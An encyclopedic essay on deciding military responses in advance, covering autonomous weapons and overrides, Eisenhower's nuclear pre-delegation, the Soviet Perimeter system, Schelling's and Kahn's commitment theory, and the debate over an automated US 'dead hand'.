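# Deciding military responses in advance: autonomous systems and leaders who change their minds in a crisis

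## What it means to decide a military response in advance

A government decides a military response in advance when it settles, before some event, what its forces will do if the event happens. For most of history this meant written orders to officers. It can now also mean using an autonomous system, which can select and carry out an action without further human input once someone has switched it on. Fixing the response early may make a threat more believable, because carrying it out depends less on anyone's resolve at the time. It also leaves the people who face the event with a choice that they or their predecessors made without knowing the circumstances.

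In a hypothetical case, two states dispute a stretch of sea. One draws a line on the chart, announces that it will fire on any foreign ship that crosses it, and stations an uncrewed patrol vessel there with a radar, a gun and a program to do this. Ministers approve the program during a quiet spring. One night in autumn, a coastguard cutter from the other state crosses the line. It is moving slowly and may have engine trouble, and the two states' foreign ministers are to meet in two days. An aide wakes the defence minister, who signed the order in spring but would now much rather hail the cutter than fire on it.

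The instruction in the vessel's program is a response rule, which tells the system to take a particular action if it detects a particular event. By loading it, the ministers pre-delegated the response, meaning that they gave a subordinate or machine authority, before the event, to carry it out without a fresh decision by the leader. The defence minister's change of mind is a departure, which means choosing, or only wanting to choose, something other than the planned response. An override is any means of cancelling or halting what the system would otherwise do, such as a radio command to the vessel. Departures and overrides can each exist without the other. For example, a minister may want a different response but have no way to stop the planned one. People also tend to assume that their future wishes will resemble their present ones, which psychologists call projection bias. This is one reason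 why a rule that looked right in spring may look wrong at four in the morning.

If the minister has no override, or uses it too late, the vessel fires on the cutter and the state starts a fight its leaders no longer want. If the override works, the cutter sails on unharmed and the neighbour learns that the threat was empty. Making the override easier to use reduces the risk of the first failure but increases the risk of the second.

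### Threats and what can go wrong with them

The declared line is an attempt at deterrence, a threat meant to stop an adversary from acting. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, borrows a standard definition of deterrence as persuading an opponent that the costs and risks of an action outweigh its benefits. If the cutter had already been anchored inside the line and the state had told it to leave by noon or come under fire, that would have been compellence, a threat meant to make an adversary act or give something up. The distinction is not always clear, and Sacks reports that Chinese strategists tend to write about deterrence in a sense that includes both.

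With either kind of threat, the neighbour cannot directly observe the state's resolve, meaning how willing it is to fight over what is at stake, and a threat is easy to announce. So a state may look for a commitment, an arrangement that removes a later choice or attaches a penalty to it, so that others expect the promised action. Political scientists call it tying hands when a state makes a threat believable by making it impossible, or damaging to itself, to back down later. The patrol vessel is close to a literal case. Sacks suggests that openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation could signal determination, because humans no longer decide whether to fire once an adversary crosses a preset line.

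A believable threat can still make a crisis more dangerous. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or is pushed into war by haste or error. If the neighbour expects the patrol vessel to fire within seconds of a crossing, it has a reason to sink the vessel before sending any ship near the line. Sacks also distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. Accidental escalation starts from an event nobody intended, such as a radar fault that shows a fishing boat on the wrong side of the line. Inadvertent escalation starts from a deliberate act that affects the adversary in an unexpected way. For example, the state moves its vessel two miles forward as a precaution, and the neighbour mistakes the move for the start of a seizure.

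### Eisenhower's instructions

Pre-delegation is much older than computers. Feaver and Geers (2017) point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that for centuries naval captains sailed with orders telling them what their governments expected while they were out of reach. The best-documented modern case is nuclear. In the 1950s US President Dwight Eisenhower had to consider that a Soviet attack might kill him, or cut his communications, before he could order a reply. According to the chronology in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he asked for a policy on advance authorisation in March 1956. Late that year he authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and detailed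 instructions to senior commanders in 1959.

The government confirmed all this by releasing papers in 1998. It released the full set of instructions only in April 2001, with some passages still censored (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*).

These response rules had conditions. The heads of the Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others, could use nuclear weapons when events moved too fast for the president to make a specific decision. "Minor" incidents did not justify nuclear use. An attack on US forces abroad had to target "major" forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2001), but it did not have to be nuclear. Burr notes that the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons if Soviet-bloc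 armies had overrun US troops in West Germany with conventional weapons alone.

A commander's freedom to act depended on the target. He had almost automatic authority to act against incoming bombers. A later release by the National Security Archive shows that in the other cases he had to "make every effort" consistent with preserving his command to reach the president. If the Soviet Union had attacked only US forces overseas, he could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* describes the authority as effective only until someone could communicate with the president or a successor.

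Some of the people who inherited the arrangement disliked it. In January 1961 the White House aide McGeorge Bundy warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, about "decisions-in-advance" that might let a subordinate who could not reach him start a thermonuclear war. Kennedy left the instructions in place through the Berlin and Cuban crises. By January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version, and Johnson approved one that was "basically the same".

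Eisenhower feared a president who could not decide, whereas the ministers with the patrol vessel face a leader who can decide but wants something else. A president who could still use a telephone would make the decision himself. Eisenhower also wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and a secret rule does little to frighten an adversary, although General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command did tell Congress that he held "conditional authority". Eisenhower's pre-delegation therefore involved very little commitment. The Soviet Perimeter system, which Feaver and Geers mention under its nickname "Dead Hand", went further towards automatic retaliation.

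The public does not know whether any US pre-delegation of this kind is still in effect. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, argues that every nuclear state gives up sole control of the ability to use its weapons at some point, regardless of who holds the formal authority, and that some do so in peacetime and others only once a conflict has begun.

### An officer and a machine under the same rule

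In November 1959 Eisenhower told the Pentagon to brief his commanders so that all would be "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit" of the instructions. The request makes sense only because he was delegating to people. An officer on the patrol vessel who saw the cutter drifting could refuse to fire, radio for guidance, or decide that whoever drew the line was thinking of invasions, not engine failures. Senior officers expect this latitude even under a direct order. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told senators that officers could raise questions about an order they thought unlawful or badly vetted before it went ahead (The Washington Times, 2017). The uncrewed vessel follows only the letter of its instructions, so it applies its rule to the cutter as it would to a destroyer.

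The officer is not always the safer choice, because judgment can also lead to violence. General Curtis LeMay, then in charge of the US bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. Nothing in the released text of Eisenhower's instructions permits a strike before an attack. Feaver and Geers regard human nature as the weak point of the practice, because a commander equipped to give a legitimate launch order without the president can also give an illegitimate one, and people further down the chain of command could not tell the two apart. A machine with a fixed rule will not depart from it, whether towards restraint or towards violence.

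Designers can build in something that resembles asking. US policy requires that a weapon which cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its operators intended must either break off or get further input from an operator, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. That helps in the cases the designers listed. If nobody thought to include a drifting cutter, the vessel has no reason to pause. (Systems that learned their behaviour from data are harder still to predict, since nobody wrote their rule out line by line.)

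### Who can stop it

US policy classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, with little regard to how sophisticated the technology is. A semi-autonomous or "human in the loop" weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. The patrol vessel would be one if it tracked the cutter, aimed, and then waited for approval. A "human on the loop" weapon can fire without approval, but a person watches and can halt it. A "human out of the loop" weapon needs no further intervention. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers both supervised and unsupervised systems, so one can't tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether an override exists.

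For a leader who has changed her mind, the important distinction is slightly different, namely whether anyone can stop the system in time. In practice, she cannot stop a supervised vessel if its operator gets only four seconds' warning or if the neighbour has jammed its radio link. Requiring a person's approval before firing also doesn't guarantee that the attack can be called off afterwards. The official "semi-autonomous" category includes fire-and-forget missiles, which home in on a target by themselves once a person has chosen it and launched them.

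*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes CAPTOR, a US deep-water mine from 1979 that detected hostile submarines by sound and released a torpedo without further human oversight. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thinks the risk of a mistaken attack was extremely low, because the mine did not attack surface ships and friendly submarines knew where the minefields lay. By contrast, Pentagon leaders never fielded LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack whatever matched its target list. It passed its tests, but they feared unintended attacks as the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weak point to exploit.

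Officials have not settled where these categories end. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) imagines a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. Current US definitions don't make clear whether a person has still selected the targets if the swarm then hunts them down one at a time. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

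### How a missile defence carries out a rule

Ship and air defences are the most familiar machines that act on a response decided beforehand. Navies turned to them because people were too slow. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan says the US Navy developed its Aegis system because many anti-ship missiles could reach a group of ships almost at once, and live-fire failures in the 1960s had shown that existing weapons could not cope. Radar detects an object, computers merge the data from several sensors into a single track, and operators select a weapon to engage it, all within seconds according to NAVSEA, the navy's engineering command. Work describes automatic modes in which Aegis and the army's Patriot system can take that last step as well.

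To decide a response in advance, someone has to write a rule for it. The US Navy calls such rules "doctrine", and crews enter them by hand. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' combat-system manuals, refers to the "manual insertion" of doctrine into the combat system to adjust and select its automated reactions to threats. A simplified, invented rule might read: if a track is approaching this ship, is faster than a set speed, is inside a set range, and gives no friendly identification signal, engage it with missiles. Autonomous weapons also carry a library of approved target types, and Work notes that a weapon will not begin an attack on anything outside that library.

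Activating a weapon is a separate decision, and most of the human judgment goes into it. In Work's account, a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. The automatic modes are for raids too large for operators to handle track by track. Operators then supervise and can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

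The Department of Defense has kept the permission narrow. Its 2012 directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons for the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise, and ruled out selecting people as targets. Under the 2023 version, weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are also exempt from a special senior-level review if they target equipment and not personnel, Breaking Defense reported. The patrol vessel could carry such a defence against incoming missiles. The exemption would be much harder to apply to the vessel's rule about the line, because a ship that crosses a line has not attacked anything.

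That gap explains why missile defences have worked fairly well with rules set beforehand. A captain who switches on the automatic mode wants incoming missiles shot down, and will almost certainly still want it half a minute later. The missile has no crew, and destroying it commits the state to nothing further. Feaver and Geers similarly argue that the case for pre-delegating the use of nuclear weapons was much stronger for air defence, where the time to act was very short and a mistake was less likely to widen the war. The patrol vessel's rule, by contrast, has to hold for months, whatever happens between the two governments, and it ends with shots at a crewed ship. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) warns that automated self-defence could, in some settings, effectively delegate the start of an armed conflict to a machine. One of its examples is a volatile encounter between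 autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles.

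## The case for binding leaders in advance

The neighbour of the state with the patrol vessel can work out that once a cutter has crossed the line, firing on it would gain the state very little and might start a war, while letting it go would cause only some embarrassment. The defence minister can see this too, so she will probably let it go, and the neighbour need not fear the announcement made in spring. The more ruinous a threat would be to carry out, the more convincing this reasoning becomes.

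Nuclear threats are the hardest to make credible. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration suggested that it might answer even limited communist attacks with "massive retaliation", and critics doubted that any president would risk American cities over a border war in Asia. A threat to retaliate after an all-out attack raises a similar doubt, because the people it was meant to protect would already be dead and killing the attacker's population would not help them.

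Supporters of binding leaders in advance point out that a leader who is free to choose during a crisis will choose whatever looks best at the time, and the adversary can predict that choice. If she has no choice, the adversary has to plan for the threatened response, and if the adversary then stays away, nobody has to fire. On this view, the rule has to stop the minister from acting on the wish to hail the cutter.

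### The power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that in bargaining "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate", and he explained the idea with the sale of a house. A buyer would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay up to $20,000, so insisting that he will go no higher than $16,000 achieves nothing. He therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet changes his incentives, because any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him. Once he shows the seller the contract, a seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept.

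Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he hit on this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing people bind themselves. Union officials, for example, stir up their members before wage talks so that management can see the officials would lose their posts if they settled for less.

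A commitment works only if the other side can see and understand it; otherwise it is "a needless surrender of flexibility". If the commitment is made to a third party, that person must also be hard to reach. In Schelling's example, a buyer bets a third party that he will not pay more than a set price. If the seller can find the third party, he can offer him a small sum to release the buyer, and the bargaining starts again. Schelling concluded that a contract of this kind mostly moves the negotiation to somebody else, in the hope that this person will be less available or less inclined to give way. An override on an autonomous patrol vessel has the same effect. If the defence minister can cancel the vessel's preset rule by radio, the neighbouring country's foreign minister will call and ask her to do so. On this argument, the vessel should have no override, or the override should be given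 to an official whom foreign governments cannot easily find.

Schelling also acknowledged the worst case. If two parties bargain by letter, and an offer becomes binding once signed, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. Both are then committed to incompatible prices, and there is no sale. Two states could make the same mistake by drawing overlapping lines on a chart and posting an armed uncrewed vessel to enforce each one, and the result could be fighting.

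### Chicken and the doomsday machine

Strategists usually discuss the problem as a game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both may die. Each driver would rather lose face than crash, so a driver who knows the other will go straight does better to swerve. In *On Escalation* (1965), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described how a skilful player might exploit this. He gets into the car visibly drunk, puts on dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out of the window at high speed. Kahn wrote that the player wins if his opponent is watching, but has a problem if the opponent is not watching or has done the same.

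A state that automates its military response may struggle to convince an adversary that it has done so. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that automation resides in software, which is difficult to demonstrate before a crisis. A state that could not prove it had automated its response would lose its flexibility without deterring anyone.

Kahn had already described an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a doomsday machine that could destroy all human life, buried deep underground and wired to a computer with sensors across the United States. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, it would set the machine off. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, and the machine did very well on most of these six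 criteria. An attacker could not dissuade or destroy it, and even an unintelligent attacker would understand what it did.

Kahn nonetheless rejected the Doomsday Machine because nobody could control it. No matter how unlikely deterrence was to fail, a failure would kill far too many people, and nobody could stop the killing once it had begun. Anyone who wants a milder version faces a tradeoff, because letting people stop the machine would also make its response less certain.

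### Paying early or paying late

A leader can show resolve without binding herself. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, a 1997 article by the political scientist James Fearon, compares two methods. One is sinking costs, which means spending something now that she cannot recover, such as the money it takes to mobilise troops. The other is tying hands, which in Fearon's main example means making a public promise that voters will punish her for breaking.

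If a state that had drawn a line at sea bought twenty expensive patrol ships, its neighbour might infer that it cared about that stretch of water, since a state that cared little would not have paid for them. But when the neighbour challenges the line, the money is gone whether or not the ships fire, so having spent it gives the minister no new reason to fire. A public vow does give her a new reason, and she loses nothing by making it if the neighbour never tests it.

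Fearon built a mathematical model of each method. Leaders did not bluff in either model, meaning they never paid for a signal, or staked their reputation on one, and then gave way when challenged. They did better on average by tying their hands, even though this produced a higher risk of war, because a leader who has made retreat painful will sometimes fight over a stake that she would otherwise have let go. The gain is an average across many crises, so it may be of little benefit to the people caught in one that ends in war.

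A machine without an override binds a leader more tightly than anything in Fearon's model, where a leader can always back down and take the punishment. Survey experiments have since found some evidence that automation makes a threat more believable, and Horowitz has imagined a naval blockade whose ships enforce it without human approval.

### Threats with some chance in them

Nothing so far explains why the response has to be certain. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) worked out when threatening to do something terrible with some probability is better than threatening to do it for certain. The patrol vessel example can illustrate his calculation.

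Suppose the neighbour gets 0 if it stays behind the line, 1 if it crosses and nobody fires, and −X if the vessel fires. The state that owns the vessel gets 1 if the neighbour stays away, 0 if the neighbour crosses and the vessel holds its fire, and −Y if the vessel fires. If the vessel fires on a crossing ship with probability q, crossing is worth (1 − q) − qX to the neighbour on average. This is less than 0 when q is greater than 1/(1 + X), so the neighbour stays away. If X is 9, any chance of firing above 10 per cent is enough.

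A higher q would do no harm if the threat always worked. Schelling supposed that it fails with some probability P, perhaps because the neighbour never received the warning or its cutter has lost its engine. The owner's average result is (1 − P) − PqY. If P is 5 per cent and Y is 50, a vessel certain to fire gives the owner −1.55, which is worse than the 0 it would get by making no threat. A vessel that fires 12 per cent of the time gives it +0.65 and still deters a rational neighbour. With these numbers, the threat is worth making only if q is between 10 and 38 per cent.

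(Schelling noted that the sum assumes P does not depend on q. If some adversaries are simply bolder than others, raising q will deter a few more of them.)

A threat is also more dangerous to make if the weapon may go off after the other side has complied. Schelling compared it to a guard dog that bites innocent passers-by in proportion to its readiness to bite intruders. If we call that proportion a and set the other failures aside, the threat is worth making only if q is below 1/(a(1 + Y)). That limit is about 39 per cent when a is one in twenty, but about 8 per cent when a is one in four. A q below 8 per cent is too low to deter the neighbour, so in that case no threat is worth making.

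A gamble needs commitment just as much as a certain response does, even though all this makes it look like a softer alternative. Once the cutter crosses, the minister would rather not take the gamble. A machine could be useful because it would carry out the gamble anyway.

In a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", Schelling considered threats whose outcome the person making them does not fully control. In his best-known version, the brink of war is a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down, rather than a cliff edge where one can stand and decide whether to jump. A leader who would never choose nuclear war can still believably step a little further down the slope, for example by putting forces on alert or sending ships close to the enemy's. Each step adds some risk that events will get out of everyone's control, and her opponent shares that risk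 until one of them backs off.

Autonomous systems could create a risk of escalation that leaders do not fully control. Paul Scharre, who helped to write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, discusses this in *Army of None* (2018) as a "mad robot" theory, a name that recalls President Richard Nixon's hope that North Vietnam would think him mad enough to do anything. In the robot version, the leader can be sane as long as nobody can be sure what the machines will do. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a nuclear state with weak conventional forces and a high tolerance for risk might try this. It could automate part of its nuclear command so that nobody knew exactly what would trigger a launch, and hope that a stronger enemy would then limit its attack.

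The calculation about the guard dog counts against this. Schelling's threatener picks a probability within a known range, but the owner of an erratic machine does not know q. A machine that behaves strangely when an enemy crosses the line may also do so when the enemy doesn't cross, and an enemy that expects trouble either way has less reason to stay behind the line.

### Keeping within orders

Another argument for machines is that they are more predictable than people. On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Strategic Air Command moved to DEFCON 2, the alert level just below readiness for imminent nuclear war. General Thomas Power, the commander who had told Congress about his "conditional authority", then addressed his forces over the radio in plain English, where Soviet listeners could hear him. Washington had approved the alert, but nobody there had authorised him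 to speak openly. He urged his officers to stay calm and avoid mistakes, but he had still sent Moscow a signal that President Kennedy had not chosen, at a time when Kennedy was trying to control every signal himself.

A system with a set procedure for raising the alert would have sent only the coded order. Power's broadcast did not start a war, and it is hard to show that it changed what the Soviet leaders did, so the episode proves only that senior officers improvise. It is still a fair objection to the assumption that leaving people in charge means leaving the president in charge. The argument also does not address a machine that follows its orders perfectly after a false alarm.

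### Perimeter

The Soviet Union put some of these ideas into practice. Its leaders feared a decapitating strike, an attack that kills the people who can order retaliation before they do so. An enemy that thinks such a strike will work has a reason to attack first, and leaders who expect one have a reason to launch at the first sign of trouble. Both reasons are much weaker if retaliation will follow even when the leaders are killed.

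Horowitz and colleagues describe how the system, called Perimeter, seems to have worked, drawing largely on interviews with former Soviet officers. It lay idle until someone in authority activated it during a crisis. It then monitored a network of sensors for the light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected one, it checked for contact with the General Staff, the military high command. If no order to halt came within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it passed the authority to launch to duty officers in an underground bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, says there were three of them. These officers would fire small command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch codes to the missiles in their silos.

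People who were close to the Soviet project contradict one another. In the early 1990s Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, described a system that would launch everything automatically once someone had switched it on in a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on arms, said the system was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic. Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff strategist, said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, agreed that one had been designed and that a marshal had turned it down. Horowitz and colleagues note that the denials may refer only to a fully automatic version. If so, most of the accounts fit a single history, in which the Soviets decided against a system that would launch by itself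 and instead built one that handed the decision to officers.

Even how the waiting period worked is uncertain. Valery Yarynich, one of the system's developers, said it applied when the line to the General Staff was still open. If the period passed with no further sign of attack, the system shut itself down, on the assumption that someone in charge was alive. If the line was dead, the officers received their authority at once.

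The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, released about two decades earlier, the title character complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it, and Schelling would have agreed. But according to the former officers, Perimeter was meant to influence the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, instead of having to choose between firing at once and perhaps never firing. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and the system would do nothing, but if it was true, the reply would follow even if he was dead. The most attractive argument for deciding a response in advance may be that it gives leaders a reason to slow down.

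The evidence that Perimeter also protected the leadership is weaker. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, write that once Washington learned of the system, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If that is right, Perimeter deterred an attack on them because word of it leaked.

Perimeter binds leaders less tightly than its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests. A living leader in touch with the General Staff could stop it, and the officers in the bunker could refuse to act. Like Eisenhower's instructions, it was designed for a leader who could not give an order, but did little to bind one who had changed his mind. Since the Cold War, Russian commanders have said that the system still works. When the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it online in summer 2025, President Donald Trump replied that he had ordered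 two nuclear submarines to new positions.

### An American dead hand

In a 2019 article, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had both worked on US nuclear command, proposed that the United States consider having the president approve a response to each kind of attack in advance. An artificial intelligence system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin worried that the country would otherwise have too little time to detect an attack, decide what to do and direct its forces. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, while a hypersonic cruise missile might take six.

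They stressed that, unlike Perimeter, the system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, without waiting for an explosion or for contact with the leadership to be lost. That makes it faster, but it also removes the feature that let a Soviet leader wait, since a nuclear explosion on a country's own soil is much better evidence of an attack than radar tracks.

Lowther and McGiffin did not insist on the automated system, admitted that artificial intelligence was "no panacea", and listed three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first on warning, or station missiles close to its rivals so that they too had little time to respond and might prefer to negotiate.

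Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre and wanted AI used almost everywhere except in nuclear command and control. He told a conference that he had read the article and that his answer was "No. We do not", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). Official policy has stayed close to his view. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

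Some critics thought the danger from new Russian weapons had been exaggerated. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) argues that the Avangard glide vehicle, though hard to track, gives the president more warning than an ordinary intercontinental missile because it is slower over a long route. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo cannot reach inland targets such as an air base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast do threaten Washington, but they have done so for decades. O'Brien also saw simpler remedies for the risk that leaders will die or lose contact, such as mobile command posts, aerial refuelling for the president's aircraft, or sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if the government has been destroyed.

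A related reply is that the United States does not need to hurry. Horowitz told Field that a country whose forces can survive a first strike can absorb some changes in speed, because it can always retaliate. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* adds that only some scenarios, such as launching on warning, leave leaders mere minutes, and that in others they may have days or weeks. Lowther and McGiffin had anticipated part of this. Riding out a first strike means accepting that many Americans die in it, and perhaps the president too. But a faster response would not save most of them unless the threat of it had prevented the attack. So the argument depends on whether a computer would deter enemies who are not deterred by submarines hidden at sea, and it is hard to see why it would deter many of them.

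Other objections concern the machine's information. O'Brien expected an adversary to feed false data to American sensors before a war and to attack the sensors and communications during it. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player can always see every stone, while a warning system might have false or missing data. Nobody has fought a nuclear war with missiles, so designers would have to train the system on simulations. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, feared that several countries might install such systems in secret. One country's precautions could then set off another's within moments, much as trading algorithms reacting to one another can crash a stock market.

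Some replies conceded a good deal. CSIS's *Bad Idea* allows that the diagnosis may be correct but rejects the remedy. In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) used public sources to identify 99 of the systems that make up US nuclear command. They judged about 39 per cent of these to be plausible candidates for deep learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data. Most of the uses they envisaged were in communications and signal processing, far from the decision to launch.

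Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man by demanding perfection from machines when people under stress are prone to bias and groupthink. He argued that the country had avoided nuclear disaster through layers of protection, and that an automated system would have layers too. That is a reasonable point about reliability, but it leaves open what happens when a president no longer wants the response the system is reliably carrying out.

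In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) propose a system in which a newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of his choice but leave the decision to him. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and people would step in if they disagreed. In a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary that he had done so.

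This proposal is much closer to Schelling's idea than Perimeter was, because the adversary hears about it. It also lets the president wait to bind himself until he knows which crisis he is in, although he would still have chosen the responses in calmer times. Lowther and McGiffin concede that it may seem implausible for a president to choose them at all. They do not say whether he could switch back after switching to automatic. If he could, an adversary might expect him to do so at the last moment. Otherwise, he would need to have chosen the right response to every scenario on the list.

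## The case for letting leaders change course

A president who fills in Lowther and McGiffin's scenario list soon after taking office may be bound by the answers three years later, in a crisis that resembles none of the scenarios. Better engineering would not remove this problem, which Scharre discusses in *Army of None*. Even a system that never malfunctions, is never deceived by an enemy, and follows its instructions exactly will do what the leaders wanted when they programmed it, which may not be what they want when it acts.

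David Danks, then a professor of philosophy and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scharre that such a program is "a snapshot of the preferences and desires at that moment in time". Danks thought that people predict their own wishes fairly well in familiar situations and much less well in completely new ones. An air-defence officer who has handled hundreds of simulated missile raids can say with some confidence what she will want done about the next one. The minister who approved the patrol vessel's rule had never dealt with a foreign cutter drifting over the line two days before a diplomatic meeting. Serious crises are usually new to the people in them. When a missile brought down a U-2 spy plane over Cuba, President Kennedy's advisers no longer wanted the attack they had agreed on.

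Some governments will bind themselves without meaning to. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre argue that leaders who use autonomous systems in a crisis commit themselves to actions specified in advance, "even if they would rather not". In *Army of None*, a 2018 Carnegie Council talk, Scharre gave the example of the Sea Hunter, a $20 million US Navy ship that can follow enemy submarines with nobody on board. If an enemy jams its radio link and sends a boarding party, nobody ashore can control the ship, so its response must already be programmed, even if that response is to let the boarders take it. The navy would be unlikely to publish the planned response, so the boarders would have no reason to fear it.

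### Learning something and losing one's nerve

The snapshot argument shows that a leader's wishes can change, but not that the later wish is better. The minister's wish at four in the morning is also a snapshot, formed just after she woke up. A lot depends on why she changed her mind. She may have learned something, for example that the cutter's engine has failed and its crew is calling for help. Or she may have learned nothing new, and be unwilling, now that the moment has come, to risk a war that she knew in spring firing could start.

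If the leader has learned that the crossing was an accident, binding her to the earlier decision does harm, because the vessel fires on people who were not challenging anyone and whom no threat could have deterred. If she has only lost her nerve, binding her helps, since a neighbour that knows she cannot act on her fear will stay behind the line. This benefit comes entirely from deterring crossings. If a deliberate challenger crosses anyway, firing on it may be as ruinous as she fears.

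In the earlier patrol vessel example, deterrence was worth 1 to the owner, firing lost the owner 50, the threat failed one time in twenty, and a vessel certain to fire averaged −1.55. A minister who always cancels gets 0, because her neighbour knows this and crosses at will. If every failure is a ship that has drifted over the line by accident, a minister who cancelled only after accidents would get 0.95, because her threat would stop every deliberate crossing and she would never fire on a drifting ship. If firing lost the owner only 10, the vessel that always fires would average 0.45 and do better than the minister who always cancels. The two are level when the loss from firing is 19.

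The economics paper *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a similar conflict within one person, who is planning how to divide a fixed sum between spending soon and saving for later. When the time comes to spend, she will have learned how badly she needs the money. She will also be tempted to overspend, because she will give the later period only a fraction, β, of the weight she gives it now. She should leave herself every choice if she will face no temptation (β = 1), and no choice if she has nothing to learn about her needs.

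When she expects both, the answer depends on how strong the temptation is compared with how much she might learn. In the simplest version of the model, her need for money is either low or high. If β is smaller than the low need divided by the high need, she should fix a single amount in advance. If it is larger, she should allow herself some choice. For example, if a hard year makes money one and a half times as valuable to her as an ordinary year, the threshold is two-thirds. A person who will value the future at only half its proper weight, a β of one-half, should then give up the choice.

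Amador and colleagues point out that the trade-off arises only because nobody else can check what the saver has learned. If an outsider could verify that the year was hard, she could sign a contract that released extra money only in hard years. The minister would like a similar rule that holds fire only after genuine accidents. But the vessel's sensors detect a ship on the wrong side of the line whether or not it crossed by accident. The cases differ in what the minister has found out and why she wants to stop, and nobody could have written that into the program in spring. She cannot easily prove it to the neighbour either, because a minister who had lost her nerve would also claim to have learned something.

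(The comparison with saving only goes so far. A saver binds herself to control her own temptation, whereas a state does it to influence somebody else. Even a minister with perfect nerve might want a visible commitment if her neighbour doubted her.)

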